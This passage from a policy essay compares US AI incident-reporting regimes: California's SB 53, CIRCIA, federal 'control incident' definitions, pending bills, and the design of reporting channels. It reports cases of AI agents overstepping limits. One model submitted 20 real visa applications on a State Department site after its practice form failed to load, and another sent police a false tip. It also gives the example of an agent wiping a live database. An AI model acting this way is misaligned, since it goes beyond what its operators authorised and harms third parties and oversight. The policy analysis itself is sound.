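SB 53 would therefore do little about most of the failures that CIRCIA misses. The utility in the table has no duty to report under SB 53 because it does not develop frontier models, and the model's developer has none because lost billing data injures nobody. If the agent had disrupted water treatment and made people ill, the developer might have to report a loss of control. The state could still learn of the dangerous capability another way, since the largest developers must regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic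 risk from internal use of their models.

SB 53 adds coverage of deceptive models before anyone is harmed, but CIRCIA is much better at catching ordinary security failures. Under SB 53, if a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights and no injury or catastrophe followed, the developer would have no critical safety incident to report to California.

Congress may yet override SB 53. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Anyone applying SB 53 should check for later federal action and for amendments to the state definition.

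### What the federal government is building

The executive branch has moved faster than Congress on plans for a central place to report AI incidents. In October 2026 the White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process, according to Hoefer. The next day NIST, the NSA and CISA published their joint practices, which include channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with all three agencies. Those practices are voluntary, and unlike CIRCIA, the task force's statement does not create a legal duty with penalties.

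The practices define a "super intelligence control incident", using the administration's term for advanced AI. It occurs when an agent takes significant actions without instruction and compromises its operator's limits, whether "explicit or implicit". An agent that wipes a live database could meet this definition even if its owner never thought to forbid that. Actions that result from an attacker's planted instructions do not count as the primary cause of a control incident, because somebody instructed the agent.

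NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source of the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. The two can overlap but are "not coextensive". CISA's endorsement of a separate category makes it less likely that the agency will stretch CIRCIA to cover every runaway agent.

An episode that Anthropic disclosed the same month shows why the category is useful. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department said its systems were never compromised, so there is little for CIRCIA's definition to cover, but Hoefer thinks the episode fits the new category well. In another case, a model sent Philadelphia police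 a false tip in July, and Anthropic did not detect it until late September. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer notices would not have shortened that delay, so better monitoring matters as much as the reporting rule.

Congress has several bills to choose from, though all were still being proposed or negotiated in mid-September. One introduced in June would make frontier developers report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). That would cover the failure that both CIRCIA and SB 53's incident definition leave out. One of the 11 bills in Saxena's count combines incident reporting with outside audits. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a Senate vote on their own AI bill in September, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).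 LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes separate talks among Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune on a bipartisan safety bill.

### Who should receive the reports, and what for

Much of the disagreement over definitions is about what reports are for. Wei and Heim distinguish learning from past failures from holding firms responsible for them, and they found that few reporting systems do both. Pilots report their own mistakes to a NASA-run system because NASA does not regulate airlines and the aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish pilots. The system has received more than two million reports. When the railways copied it, only 23 of about 800 companies joined, so a voluntary channel for AI could easily end up with very few participants.

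Mandatory reporting to an authority that can punish has had different results. Wei and Heim cite research finding that mandatory reporting of security breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%, possibly because companies became more careful. The choice between this kind of reporting and CIRCIA's, which limits what regulators can do with reports, depends on whether one mainly wants biased models corrected or engineers to speak frankly.

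The choice of which agency receives the reports also matters, because CISA can warn thousands of companies about a new way to manipulate AI agents but cannot order a developer to change its model. Under Ortega's proposal, the agency that receives the reports could require all relevant developers to strengthen their safeguards. That power would go far beyond what CISA has under CIRCIA, and it would give developers more reason to dispute whether an event was an incident.

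A separate definition need not require companies to file everything twice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that reporting can cost fairly little because companies bear the expense only when something goes wrong, and the government can ask for more detail about severe incidents than about minor ones. According to Wei and Heim, the US Coast Guard's National Response Center receives reports of anything from oil spills to railway accidents and passes each to the agency responsible. A similar office could take a single report from a hospital about an AI agent's failure and send it to CISA if there were signs of an attack, to a health regulator if patients were at risk, or to both. Congress would still have to decide which legal protections applied to each copy.
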